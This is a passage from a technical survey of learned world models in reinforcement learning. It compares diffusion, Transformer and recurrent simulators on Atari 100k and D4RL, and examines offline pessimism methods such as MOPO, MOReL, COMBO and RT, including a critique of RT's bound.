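*Diffusion World Model* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids recursion by predicting a sequence of states and rewards at once. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in several passes until a plausible sample remains. The paper's model takes the current state, one action and a target return, and generates the next seven states together with the rewards. Because it doesn't receive the later actions, it predicts how behaviour like that in the dataset would continue rather than what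 a new policy's actions would lead to.

The Walker2D comparison in *Reinforcement Learning*, Ding's doctoral thesis, comes from this work. The sequence model, a diffusion model, had a lower average error than the one-step model but was less accurate at first. One step ahead, the mean squared state error was 0.04 for the one-step model and 0.11 for the diffusion model. Three steps ahead, it was 0.35 and 0.45. The diffusion model was more accurate from the fourth step on, and by the seventh its error was 0.51, compared with 1.49 for the one-step model. The results varied a lot, with standard deviations often about as large as the errors. Still, this is the pattern one would expect if direct prediction is harder to learn but its errors don't compound.

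Ding and colleagues used the predictions to train value functions for three offline algorithms. The target value for a state and action is the sum of $H$ predicted rewards plus the estimated value of the state reached after $H$ steps. For two of the algorithms, TD3+BC and IQL, they also replaced the diffusion model with a four-layer Transformer, expecting the Transformer's recursive predictions to accumulate errors. The table gives D4RL scores averaged over nine datasets. The diffusion model in these results is a version that generates sequences of 32 steps.

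| Horizon $H$ | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 15 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, TD3+BC | 30 | 39 | 44 | 39 | – | – |
| Transformer, IQL | 43 | 47 | 50 | 45 | – | – |
| Diffusion, TD3+BC | 47 | 54 | – | 55 | 59 | 58 |
| Diffusion, IQL | 53 | 58 | – | 58 | 58 | 59 |

Their main comparison used eight-step sequences and the best horizon for each dataset. The Transformer scored 44 and 52, and the diffusion model scored 68 and 64. Ding and colleagues attribute the difference to compounding error, but their results by horizon suggest other causes. At a horizon of 1, the method uses only one predicted reward and one predicted state, so errors can't compound, yet the diffusion model already led by 17 points with TD3+BC and 10 with IQL. At a horizon of 7, it led by 16 and 13. The gap should have grown much more if compounding were the main cause.

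One likely cause is the target return, because Ding and colleagues tried several values on each dataset for the diffusion model but only one per robot for the Transformer. The Transformer's drop between horizons 5 and 7 may come from compounding prediction errors, but the scores vary too much between training runs to be sure.

The experiment is also weak evidence about Transformer simulators in general, because Ding and colleagues set every action after the first to zero in the Transformer's input. The model therefore had to predict what the robot would do next without those actions, whereas OTTO and TWM receive every action.

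### Training on the model's own predictions

Another remedy keeps recursive prediction but makes training resemble a roll-out. The simulator starts from a real state, predicts several steps using its own output, and receives a penalty for the error at each step:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\lVert s_{t+h}-\hat s_{t+h}\rVert^2,\qquad \hat s_{t+h}=f(\hat s_{t+h-1},a_{t+h-1}),\qquad \hat s_t=s_t.$$

In *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics* (2024), the network predicts the difference between its own last prediction and the next real state. If it placed the torso too far forward at one step, its target for the next step includes the correction, so it can learn to move back towards the real trajectory. The paper's offline experiments train policies on roll-outs of 100 steps.

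Training a Transformer on its own predictions is slow because it has to generate them one after another, whereas with true histories one pass trains all 20 predictions in a window at once. The method can also penalise correct predictions when several futures are possible. Suppose the recorded ball bounced off the post to the right, but the simulator samples a bounce to the left. The loss then penalises the simulator for predicting that the ball keeps moving left, although that would be correct physics.

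Adding noise to the training data takes less computation because it needs no roll-outs. *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017) adds zero-mean random noise to both the inputs and the outputs, which exposes the network to slightly wrong states. But a simulator's own errors are often systematic. If a model always underestimates how fast the torso tips over, its predictions will drift in one direction, and symmetric noise does little to prepare it for that. The 2017 paper also measures the error over $H$ recursive steps on held-out data, but only for analysis, not for training.

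## Online agents: using the simulator to save real interactions

Online agents limit compounding error by keeping their roll-outs short and by retraining the simulator on new data from the real environment. Researchers often test them on Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows 100,000 real steps, or just under two hours of play, in each of 26 games. The usual measure, as *JEDI* (2026) defines it, is the *human-normalised score*, given here in per cent:

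$$100\times\frac{\text{agent}-\text{random}}{\text{human}-\text{random}}.$$

Random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%. An agent's mean and median over the 26 games can differ widely because a few games allow scores far above the human level.

### The training loop

Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1991 already alternated between real and simulated experience. IRIS follows the same pattern, and its policy learns only from simulated steps:

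1. Play 200 steps of the real game with the current policy.
2. Add the frames, actions, rewards and episode ends to a store of past experience, the replay buffer.
3. Update the simulator 200 times on random 20-step stretches from the buffer.
4. Update the policy 200 times. For each update, pick 64 real frames from the buffer and continue from each one inside the simulator for up to 20 steps, with the policy choosing the actions.
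5. Go back to the first step.

Twenty steps are only 1.3 seconds of play, so most rewards lie beyond the end of a roll-out. A value network $V$ estimates them. Its training target combines the predicted rewards with its own estimates for later frames:

$$\Lambda_t=\hat r_t+\gamma\big[\lambda\,\Lambda_{t+1}+(1-\lambda)\,V(\hat x_{t+1})\big],\qquad \Lambda_H=V(\hat x_H),$$

where $\hat x_t$ is a simulated frame and $H$ is the length of the roll-out. If the simulator ends the episode at step $t$, the target is just $\hat r_t$. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to predicted rewards, and IRIS uses 0.95. The policy learns to favour actions for which $\Lambda_t$ is higher than $V(\hat x_t)$.

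IRIS uses a discount factor of 0.995, so the next 20 rewards carry only 9.5% of the total discount weight. A reward 200 steps away can still influence the policy, because some roll-outs start close to it and raise $V$ for the states near it. Roll-outs that end in those states then pass the higher value back to earlier states.

### Counting real and simulated steps

IRIS trains for 600 rounds and plays the real game in 500 of them, which gives $500\times200=100{,}000$ real steps. Policy training starts after round 50, so the number of simulated steps is at most

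$$550\times200\times64\times20=140{,}800{,}000.$$

That is 1,408 simulated steps for each real one, or about 109 days of simulated play compared with 1.85 hours of real play. Micheli and colleagues note that Atari agents without a data limit usually train on 50 million real steps. The simulator also trains on each real step nearly 1,500 times on average.

Simulated steps cannot fully replace real ones, because they contain only what the simulator has learned from the recordings. In a separate experiment, Micheli and colleagues gave IRIS 100 times as many real steps but only about twice as many training updates. Its mean score rose from 105% to 749% and its median from 29% to 121%.

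Robine and colleagues tried the opposite with TWM, keeping the full amount of training but allowing only 10,000, 25,000 or 50,000 real steps. The extra training per real step significantly improved the score in only one of the four games they tested, Up N Down. In some cases the score fell, possibly because the simulator overfitted.

### How new data correct the simulator

If a Pong simulator lets the ball bounce off empty space just above the paddle, a policy that relies on this will miss the ball in the real game. Training the simulator on the recorded miss corrects the error. If the simulator instead underestimates an action, for example by missing a reward, the error is harder to correct because the policy avoids that action. Agents therefore need some randomness in their actions. IRIS picks a random action 1% of the time and rewards its policy for staying somewhat unpredictable.

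Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, tested how much agents depend on these corrections. They stopped updating the simulator at different points but kept collecting real data and training the policy, up to 1.5 times the usual training length. Pong scores range from −21 to 21.

| Simulator frozen | DreamerV3 | DIAMOND | TWISTER | Simulus | STORM |
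|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.0 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 14.8 | 20.4 |
| At 100% of usual training | −21.0 | 11.4 | 8.8 | 18.9 | 20.0 |
| At 75% | −21.0 | 14.5 | 7.4 | 18.2 | 11.6 |
| At 50% | −19.0 | 16.2 | 19.2 | 20.5 | −7.2 |

If continued correction were essential, freezing the simulator should hurt performance, and freezing it earlier should hurt more. DreamerV3, DIAMOND and TWISTER did perform worse with a frozen simulator, but freezing it earlier did not make them worse still. STORM's final scores fit the prediction better, while Simulus did at least as well with a frozen simulator. With one training run per agent, the differences between freezing points may be noise. The results support the idea that self-correction partly explains these agents' success, at least in some cases, and Lu and colleagues draw a similar conclusion.

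### Unexplored levels, rare rewards and old data

New data can correct the simulator only if the agent reaches the relevant part of the game. In Frostbite, the player has to build an igloo and then return to it to finish the first level, which rarely happens by chance. Micheli and colleagues describe a "double exploration problem" in which the agent must first reach the next level by chance often enough for the simulator to learn it, and the policy must then find it again inside the simulator. IRIS scored 259 points on Frostbite with 100,000 real steps and only 290 with 10 million. In Krull, the agent moved between levels more often, and the simulator reproduced them well.

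Freeway gives a reward only for crossing the whole road, and a random policy almost never gets it within 100,000 steps. Until it does, the simulator has no example of a reward to learn from. Micheli and colleagues solved this by making the policy's choices much less random in this game, so that it sometimes kept pressing "up" for long enough to cross. After a few real crossings, the simulator learned to predict the reward. Published scores for TWISTER and STORM on Freeway are 32 and 34, but they scored 0 and 0.2 when Lu and colleagues ran each once. An average over several runs can hide runs that score almost nothing.

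Old data can also drown out the corrections. Suppose training keeps pace with data collection and draws uniformly from the buffer. A step recorded after a fraction $u$ of the run competes with few others at first and with more and more later, so its expected number of uses is proportional to $\ln(1/u)$. The share of all training spent on the first fraction $x$ of the data is then

$$\int_0^x\ln\frac1u\,du=x\,(1-\ln x).$$

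For $x=0.19$ this is about one half, which matches Robine and colleagues' calculation that half of the training goes to the first 19,000 steps. The last 10,000 steps, which come from the best policies, get only 0.5%.

TWM instead draws step $i$ with a probability proportional to $\exp(-v_i/20)$, where $v_i$ is the number of times it has drawn that step before. A step that has been drawn 20 fewer times than another is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn next, and both halves of the data get about the same share of the training. In the games that Robine and colleagues compared, this lowered the simulator's prediction loss at the end of training and raised the agent's score.

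Agents without a simulator can also overfit to early data when they reuse it heavily. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes resetting part of the network as one remedy.

### From TransDreamer to TWISTER

TransDreamer (2022) replaced the recurrent network in Dreamer's simulator with a Transformer. It did better than Dreamer on puzzles that require long-term memory, and *DreamFormer* (2026) describes TransDreamer's performance as comparable to that of DreamerV2. It was not tested on Atari 100k, so it can't be compared with later agents on that benchmark.

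The policy in IRIS (2022) takes images as input, so the program has to decode each simulated step into a frame. The policy in TWM (2023) uses the compressed latent state instead. Once trained, it can play without running the Transformer, which makes it about three times as fast on an ordinary processor. STORM (2023) shortened the sequence by merging each state and action into one token. Unlike TWM's policy, STORM's uses the Transformer's summary of the history.

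Burchi and Timofte (2025), in *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, argue that predicting the next state is too easy a task for a Transformer, because successive frames of a game are nearly identical. Their agent, TWISTER, therefore has an additional training task. Given the current state and the actions that follow, the simulator has to recognise the state that came $k$ steps later among 1,024 candidates. Leaving out some detail, the loss is

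$$\mathcal L=-\frac1K\sum_{k}\log\frac{\exp(f_k\cdot g_k(z_{t+k}))}{\sum_{j}\exp(f_k\cdot g_k(z_j))},$$

where $f_k$ is the simulator's prediction for that distance, $g_k$ turns a latent state into a vector of the same length, and $j$ runs over all the candidates. TWISTER uses $K=10$ distances, up to about two thirds of a second of play. The candidates come from randomly cropped images, so superficial details are less help in finding the right one.

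The added task affects only training, and roll-outs still proceed one step at a time. Removing the task lowered TWISTER's mean score from 162% to 112%. Keeping the task but withholding the later actions from the simulator lowered the score to 111%, since what happens next in a game depends on what the player does.

Simulus (2025), a more recent competitor, uses RetNet, a relative of the Transformer that can also run step by step like a recurrent network. Simulus has a mean score of 165% and a median of 98%, calculated from the published scores that Lu and colleagues list. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a mean of 110% for a multi-task simulator. The next table compares the agents with several that use other kinds of model or no simulator.

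| Agent | Learned model | History | Horizon | Mean | Median | Training time per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | Transformer | 20 | 20 | 105% | 29% | 3.5 days, A100 |
| TWM | Transformer | 16 | 15 | 96% | 51% | 10 hours, A100 |
| STORM | Transformer | – | – | 127% | 58% | 5–5.5 hours, RTX 3090 |
| TWISTER | Transformer | 8 | 15 | 162% | 77% | 10–11 hours, RTX 3090 |
| Simulus | RetNet | – | – | 165% | 98% | 23–25 hours, RTX 3090 |
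| DreamerV3 | Recurrent network | – | – | 112% | 49% | 4–4.5 hours, RTX 3090 |
| DIAMOND | Diffusion model | – | – | 146% | 37% | 145–150 hours, RTX 3090 |
| EfficientZero V2 | Model used for search | – | – | 243% | 129% | – |
| BBF | None | – | – | 225% | 92% | – |
| Chen and colleagues' agent | None | – | – | 180% | 105% | – |

The times on the RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, come from Lu and colleagues' reproductions. The A100 is a faster data-centre chip.

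Small differences between methods' scores mean little because papers report different scores for the same method. STORM's published mean is 127%, but *Mixture-of-World Models* reports 114% from its own reproduction, and Lu and colleagues' scores for it average 103%. Published means for DreamerV3 range from 112% to 125%.

### Whether the simulator deserves the credit

BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") is a serious challenge to the idea that simulators explain sample efficiency. It learns the value of actions directly from real data, using a larger network, heavy reuse of each recorded step and periodic resets. Its mean score of 225% is well above that of any agent in the table that practises inside a simulator. Chen and colleagues (2026) reached 180%, also without a simulator, with an agent that trains several value networks and resets layers in which a few weights have grown too large. Transformers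 can also be useful online without a learned simulator. Kachaev, Zelezetsky and colleagues used them successfully as policy and value networks for simulated robots in *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025).

BBF's score shows that good results don't require a simulator, although most agents without one do much worse than BBF. *NASDAQ* (2026) lists mean scores of 93% for its own agent, 91% for MR.Q and 65% for SPR, all of which learn action values, compared with 125% for DreamerV3. EfficientZero V2 is better evidence for learned models, because it beats BBF on the mean and the median. However, it uses its model to search through possible futures before each move, so its score is weak evidence that practising in short roll-outs helps.

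Burchi and Timofte point out that BBF's techniques could be combined with a simulator. We could measure what the simulator contributes much better by adding these techniques to TWISTER and comparing its performance with and without the simulator, keeping the network size and number of updates the same.

The evidence that Transformers in particular are responsible is even weaker. When Burchi and Timofte replaced TWISTER's Transformer with DreamerV3's recurrent network but kept the additional training task, the mean score fell from 162% to 121% and the median from 77% to 69%. They report that the two architectures performed similarly without the additional task.

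Gopher accounts for 34 of the 41 points between the two means. The Transformer version scored 22,234 in that game and the recurrent version 3,318. Over the other 25 games, the Transformer version's mean is about 128% and the recurrent version's about 120%. The recurrent version did better in 14 of the 26 games. The Gopher result also may not be reliable, since TWISTER scored only 1,817 there in Lu and colleagues' run. The comparison is therefore compatible with a modest advantage for the Transformer, but doesn't establish one across games.

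### Accurate only where the policy goes

An agent's score is an indirect test of its simulator. If $d_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varepsilon(s,a)$ is the simulator's error there, the error that matters for training this policy is roughly

$$\sum_{s,a}d_\pi(s,a)\,\varepsilon(s,a).$$

Simulator errors in states the policy doesn't visit do little harm unless they lead the policy there. The policy also changes during training. Early versions of the simulator train a weak policy and later versions train a stronger one, so no single version has to cover the whole game.

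Lu and colleagues tested the final version of each simulator by freezing it and training a new policy from scratch inside it. Agents such as TWISTER also train their original policies only on simulated experience, so the main difference is that the simulator no longer changes along with the policy. The table gives human-normalised average scores on the 26 games, with one training run per game.

| Agent | Original policy, mean | New policy, mean | Original policy, median | New policy, median | Games in which the new policy did worse |
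|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 81% | 27% | 38% | 3% | 23 |
| TWISTER | 141% | 53% | 44% | 3% | 22 |
| Simulus | 173% | 129% | 75% | 26% | 22 |
| STORM | 103% | −14% | 36% | −1% | 26 |

TWISTER's new policies were barely better than random play in the median game, although they did nearly as well as the original policies in Crazy Climber, Bank Heist and Hero. STORM's new policies scored zero in 13 games, including Krull, where random play scores about 1,600 points. This suggests that the policies got stuck repeating a useless action, so STORM's averages may make its simulator look less accurate than it is.

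In Pong, the Simulus and STORM simulators were good enough to maintain a strong policy but not to train one from scratch. When Lu and colleagues froze Simulus's simulator at the end of the usual training and continued to train the existing policy inside it, the agent scored 18.9. A new policy trained from scratch in a final Simulus simulator scored −11.6. For STORM, the scores were 20.0 and −21.0. The comparison isn't perfect, because the existing policies continued to collect real frames from which new roll-outs could start.

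Lu and colleagues also used a policy trained separately in the real game to control the simulated Pong. The simulated games had looked consistent with the agents' original policies, but with this one the ball or a paddle sometimes vanished, the ball reversed direction for no reason, and one simulator failed to respond properly to the player's actions.

Simulators can lose the ball in Pong partly because it occupies so few pixels that omitting it hardly affects the usual image loss. Lu and colleagues trained simulators on a fixed recording of Pong with an extra penalty for errors on the ball. New policies then scored 6 to 12 points higher in four of the five simulators, though the best still lost by one point on average.

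Kim describes the usual argument for simulators, which is that an agent can optimise its policy without further real trials if the simulator closely reproduces the environment. A high score on Atari 100k doesn't show that the simulator is this accurate, because the agent may have relied on real trials to correct it throughout training.

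## Offline learning: limiting what the policy can gain from simulator errors

In offline training, the agent can't collect new data to correct the simulator's errors, as it could online. The policy still moves towards the states and actions with the highest predicted return, and some of those predictions are high only because the dataset has no similar examples that would have corrected them.

### An unrecorded action that looks best

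Suppose Hopper is tilting forward, and in every recorded case the behaviour policy applied a small correcting torque. This action is worth 10 points, and the simulator, trained on many examples of it, predicts 10. The policy being trained could also try any of 100 violent lunges that are absent from the data, each really worth 4 points. The simulator's errors on the lunges are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3.

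The largest of 100 such errors is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so the highest prediction for a lunge will be around 11.5. If it is 12, a policy that maximises predicted return picks that lunge and earns 4 points instead of 10.

The simulator in this example is unbiased, but choosing the action with the highest prediction introduces a bias because it favours actions that the simulator overestimates. The bias grows when there are more unrecorded actions or when the optimiser searches them more thoroughly.

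### Subtracting the uncertainty from the reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train the policy on a penalised reward,

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ estimates the simulator's error and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $u$ is 3 for the lunge and 0.1 for the correcting torque, their scores are $12-3\lambda$ and $10-0.1\lambda$, so the torque wins once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.69. The same penalty would also reject a lunge that really was worth 12.

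The theory starts from an exact expression for the difference between simulated and real return:

$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)=\gamma\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\mathbb E\big[V(\hat s_{t+1})-V(s_{t+1})\big].$$

At each step of a simulated trajectory, the formula compares the real value of the next state drawn from the simulator, $\hat s_{t+1}$, with that of a next state drawn from the environment. If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$ and $u$ is at least the total variation error, each difference is at most $u\,r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Setting $\lambda=\gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ therefore makes the penalised return a lower bound on the real one. The policy $\hat\pi$ that maximises it satisfies

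$$J(\hat\pi)\ge\max_\pi\{J(\pi)-2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\},$$

where $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted sum of $u$ along the simulated trajectories of $\pi$. So $\hat\pi$ does nearly as well as any policy that stays where the simulator is accurate.

In practice nobody knows a valid $u$. MOPO's simulator is an ensemble of networks that each predict a mean and a standard deviation, and MOPO uses the largest predicted standard deviation as $u$. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this choice has no theoretical guarantee. They tested MOPO on two tasks that require new behaviour. In one, the data show HalfCheetah running, and the policy has to make it jump as well. In the other, the data show Ant, a four-legged robot, running straight ahead, and the policy has to make it run at a 30-degree angle. The table gives average returns.

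| Task | Best recorded episode | Standard-deviation penalty | Ensemble-disagreement penalty | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, running as recorded | – | 6,406 | 6,449 | 6,409 |
| HalfCheetah, jumping | 1,809 | 4,017 | 3,577 | −981 |
| Ant, 30 degrees | 2,312 | 2,531 | 2,256 | 19 |

The penalty did not change the average on the recorded task but made a large difference on the new ones, although the unpenalised jumping results varied widely between runs. The simulator's ability to generalise was also limited. At 45 degrees the policy earned 2,571, below the best recorded episode's 3,169. At 60 degrees it earned 841, compared with 1,954 for the best recorded episode, and at 90 degrees its return was negative.

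### Ending the episode in unknown regions

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides state–action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the simulator's total variation error there is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$. Any unknown pair sends the policy to an extra state, HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives $-\kappa$ at every step. In the Hopper example, the lunge leads to HALT, so its predicted 12 points no longer matter.

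With $\kappa=r_{\max}$ and rewards between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, the learned policy falls short of the optimal policy $\pi^*$ by at most

$$\epsilon_{\text{opt}}+\frac{4r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\delta_0+\frac{4\gamma r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha+\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[\gamma^{T_U}\big].$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the loss from imperfect optimisation in the simulator, $\delta_0$ is the error in the distribution of starting states, and $T_U$ is the number of steps before $\pi^*$ first enters an unknown region. With $\gamma=0.99$, the last term is $200\,r_{\max}$ if $\pi^*$ takes an unrecorded action immediately, which is the largest possible gap between two policies. It is about $73\,r_{\max}$ if $\pi^*$ first takes one at step 100, and $1.3\,r_{\max}$ at step 500. More data from the same behaviour policy shrink the other data-dependent terms, but the last term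 remains if the data never cover the actions $\pi^*$ takes.

MOPO's penalty is gentler than MOReL's forced ending, since a policy can pass through a doubtful region and return. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the forced ending but gives a reward of zero afterwards. This deters the policy from entering unknown regions in a hopper task, where the robot earns points by staying upright. But in a task that deducts a point per step until the robot reaches a goal, a policy could gain by entering an unknown region to stop the deductions.

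### Lowering the values of simulated actions

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, argue that uncertainty estimates from neural networks are too unreliable to build on. COMBO instead changes how the agent learns $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Each update minimises

$$\beta\big(\mathbb E_{\rho}[Q]-\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}[Q]\big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{d_f}\big[(Q-y)^2\big],$$

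where $\rho$ is the distribution of simulated pairs, $\mathcal D$ the dataset, $y$ the usual target (reward plus discounted value of the next state), and $d_f$ a mixture with a share $f$ of recorded data. The first term pushes simulated values down and recorded values up.

If $Q$ could take any value for each pair separately, and $d$ is a pair's frequency in the dataset, the minimum would be at

$$Q=y-\beta\,\frac{\rho-d}{d_f}.$$

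For an unrecorded pair, $d=0$. If the simulated data in the mixture come from $\rho$, then $d_f=(1-f)\rho$ and the deduction is $\beta/(1-f)$. With $f=0.5$ and $\beta=1.5$, the lunge's value drops from 12 to 9, below that of the correcting torque. But every unrecorded pair gets the same deduction, however accurately the simulator predicts it. *Exploiting Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Unseen State Augmentations* (2023) likewise notes that COMBO lowers the values of all simulated data, including unseen states.

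COMBO chooses $\beta$ and $f$ using only offline data, by picking the setting with the lowest simulated values relative to recorded ones. This is a practical advantage over MOPO, whose results use the roll-out length and $\lambda$ with the best final performance. Finding those requires trying policies in the real environment.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, try to avoid penalising useful actions that are missing from the recorded data. Their method predicts the next state and penalises an unrecorded action only if that state looks unfamiliar or has a lower value than the state the best recorded action would lead to. Other unrecorded actions get a bonus. The method depends heavily on the simulator's accuracy, because an unrecorded action would also get a bonus if the simulator wrongly predicted that it leads to a familiar, valuable state.

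Another approach is to train the simulator itself to be pessimistic. RAMBO (2022) adds a term to the simulator's loss that lowers the policy's predicted value, with a weight of 0.0003. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, found that raising this weight to 0.05 or 0.1 made the predicted values diverge to very negative numbers on one HalfCheetah dataset. Their method instead trains the simulator to predict next states whose value is close to the lowest value found within a distance $\xi$ of the recorded next state, so a larger $\xi$ makes the simulator more pessimistic.

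MOPO and COMBO also limit how much errors compound by keeping roll-outs short. Both start them from recorded states, and MOPO's D4RL experiments simulate only one or five steps.

### RT: a Transformer that generates backwards

RT, which He and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, decides during generation how long each trajectory should be. Its Transformer models states, actions, rewards and returns-to-go. For a forward sequence, the training objective at each step is

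$$\log P(s_t\mid\tau_{<t})+\log P(a_t\mid s_t,R_t,\tau_{<t})+\log P(r_t\mid a_t,s_t,\tau_{<t})+\log P(R_t\mid r_t,a_t,s_t,\tau_{<t}),$$

where $R_t$ is the discounted return from step $t$ on. These terms don't form a consistent prediction order, because the action depends on $R_t$ and $R_t$ depends on the action. In generation, RT samples $R_t$ first. A classifier steers this choice towards high returns, and the action follows from it.

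RT trains on reversed sequences so it can generate steps backwards. It picks a recorded state, generates steps that could have led there, and joins them to the recorded remainder of the episode. If a maze dataset contains one route to the goal, RT can produce many approaches to that route, all of which end at the real goal. An ordinary offline algorithm then learns from the recorded and generated data together.

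Ending at a real goal doesn't make the generated steps possible. If RT places the previous state on the far side of a wall, the policy learns that it can walk through the wall. RT therefore computes a "cumulative reliability" score, which despite its name is higher for less reliable trajectories:

$$\Gamma_t=\sum_{i\le t}w_i\,D_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(e_j)},$$

where $D_i$ is the total variation error at step $i$, $e_i$ an attention score and $n$ the length of the segment. Generation stops when $\Gamma_t$ exceeds a threshold $\alpha$. Until then, the reward is $r_t-\beta\,\Gamma_t/\alpha$, so the penalty never exceeds $\beta$.

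The real transition function is unknown, so RT substitutes the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on recorded transitions $(s,a,s')$. That measures whether a transition resembles the data, which is not the same as being correct. The threshold is the largest reconstruction error in the dataset, $\sigma$, multiplied by the same attention weights:

$$\alpha=\sigma\sum_{i\le t}w_i.$$

The stopping rule therefore compares a weighted average error with $\sigma$. Suppose $\sigma=0.5$, all ten steps have equal weight, and the first nine each have an error of 0.1. A tenth step with an error of 4, eight times the worst in the data, raises the average to only 0.49, so generation continues. A single impossible step stops generation only if its error is very large or attention gives it extra weight.

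He et al. sampled 50 trajectories from each of several models in a small game with a wall in front of the goal. Some trajectories from the ordinary forward and backward models crossed the wall, but none of RT's did. The next table gives D4RL scores for two offline algorithms that use no simulator, with and without RT's data.

| Dataset | IQL | IQL with RT | BCQ | BCQ with RT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
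| Hopper, medium-replay | 96.8 | 108.3 | 33.3 | 99.3 |
| Walker2D, medium-replay | 74.9 | 94.0 | 16.8 | 70.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 45.1 | 100.0 | 39.2 | 47.0 |
| Maze2D, large | 19.3 | 39.8 | 32.6 | 40.8 |
| AntMaze, large | 44.2 | 60.0 | 1.9 | 46.8 |

RT improved the score in every row, but by very different amounts. On HalfCheetah it added 55 points to IQL and 8 to BCQ, so the gain depends heavily on the algorithm that uses the data. These scores combine the effects of backward generation, high target returns and the stopping rule. RT assumes that transitions are reversible. Where they are not, He and colleagues say it can only generate forwards, so it may miss high-reward trajectories.

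### What the constant in RT's theorem must hide

RT's theorem states that the learned policy $\pi$ and the optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfy

$$|V(\pi^*)-V(\pi)|\le C\,\alpha\,\beta,$$

and calls $C$ a constant. If $C$ really were constant, setting $\beta$ to zero would make the learned policy optimal. Removing the protection against simulator errors would be the best protection.

A small example shows that this can't hold in general. Take two environments, each with one state and two actions. The recorded action earns 10 in both. The unrecorded action earns 20 in the first environment and 0 in the second. Both produce the same dataset, so a given offline method learns the same policy in both. If that policy picks the unrecorded action with probability $p$, its expected loss relative to the best action is $10(1-p)$ in the first environment and $10p$ in the second. These losses sum to 10, so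 at least one of them is 5 or more.

The theorem would therefore require $C\ge 5/(\alpha\beta)$ in one of the two environments. Since $\alpha$ comes from the dataset and is the same in both, reducing $\beta$ from 1 to 0.01 makes the required $C$ a hundred times larger. Either $C$ grows as $\beta$ shrinks, or the theorem needs an additional assumption about how well the data cover the optimal policy. For any fixed positive $\alpha$ and $\beta$, a large enough $C$ can cover the largest possible difference between two policies, but the bound then holds trivially for every policy.

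The missing quantity appears as $\mathbb E[\gamma^{T_U}]$ in MOReL's bound and as $\epsilon_u(\pi^*)$ in MOPO's. MOPO's proof fixes $\lambda$ at a value large enough to cover the simulator's errors, so taking $\lambda$ to zero is not a valid way to make the bound vanish. RT's experiments don't support using small penalties either. He and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 3 and found that a moderate value, such as 1, worked well.

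### RWM-U: long roll-outs for real robots

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, combine a MOPO-style penalty with roll-outs of 100 steps, or two seconds of movement. Their simulator, RWM-U, is a recurrent network that takes 32 steps of history and trains on its own predictions up to eight steps ahead. Five output networks share its recurrent part, and each predicts a mean $\mu^b$ for the next observation. The simulator feeds the average back as its next input, and the variance gives the penalty:

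$$\hat o_{t+1}=\frac15\sum_{b=1}^5\mu^b_{t+1},\qquad \tilde r_t=r_t-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_b\big[\mu^b_{t+1}\big].$$

On recorded trajectories of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, the variance rose with the prediction error during the roll-out. The variance could still miss errors in the recurrent part, which all five outputs share.

The policy trains in 4,096 parallel roll-outs for up to 2,500 rounds, which amounts to about a billion simulated steps, or 237 days of movement. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards in the simulator but collided or failed to walk under the real dynamics. With $\lambda$ at 2 or above, they stood still or barely moved. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 produced stable walking on ANYmal D and on Unitree G1, a humanoid. Li and colleagues call this the first such demonstration they know of on physical robots.

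They also varied the source of the million recorded steps for ANYmal D. Some came from a conventional physics simulator and the rest from the real robot, which takes about an hour to record 200,000 steps. The scores are for the real robot.

| Training data or method | Normalised score |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 steps from the physics program | 0.82 |
| 800,000 from the program, 200,000 real | 0.91 |
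| 600,000 from the program, 400,000 real | 0.78 |
| 400,000 from the program, 600,000 real | 0.59 |
| Policy that collected the real data | 0.79 |
| Online training in the physics program, without a learned simulator | 0.88 |

The best mixture beat the policy that collected the data, and slightly beat online training in the physics program. But adding more real data eventually made the results worse. Li and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, because the real recordings came from a working policy and contained few falls or other risky movements. The data from the physics program included failures from earlier stages of training. A simulator needs examples of falling to predict which actions cause a fall, so variety in the data can matter more than realism when a policy is trained offline.

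### Failing with a perfect simulator

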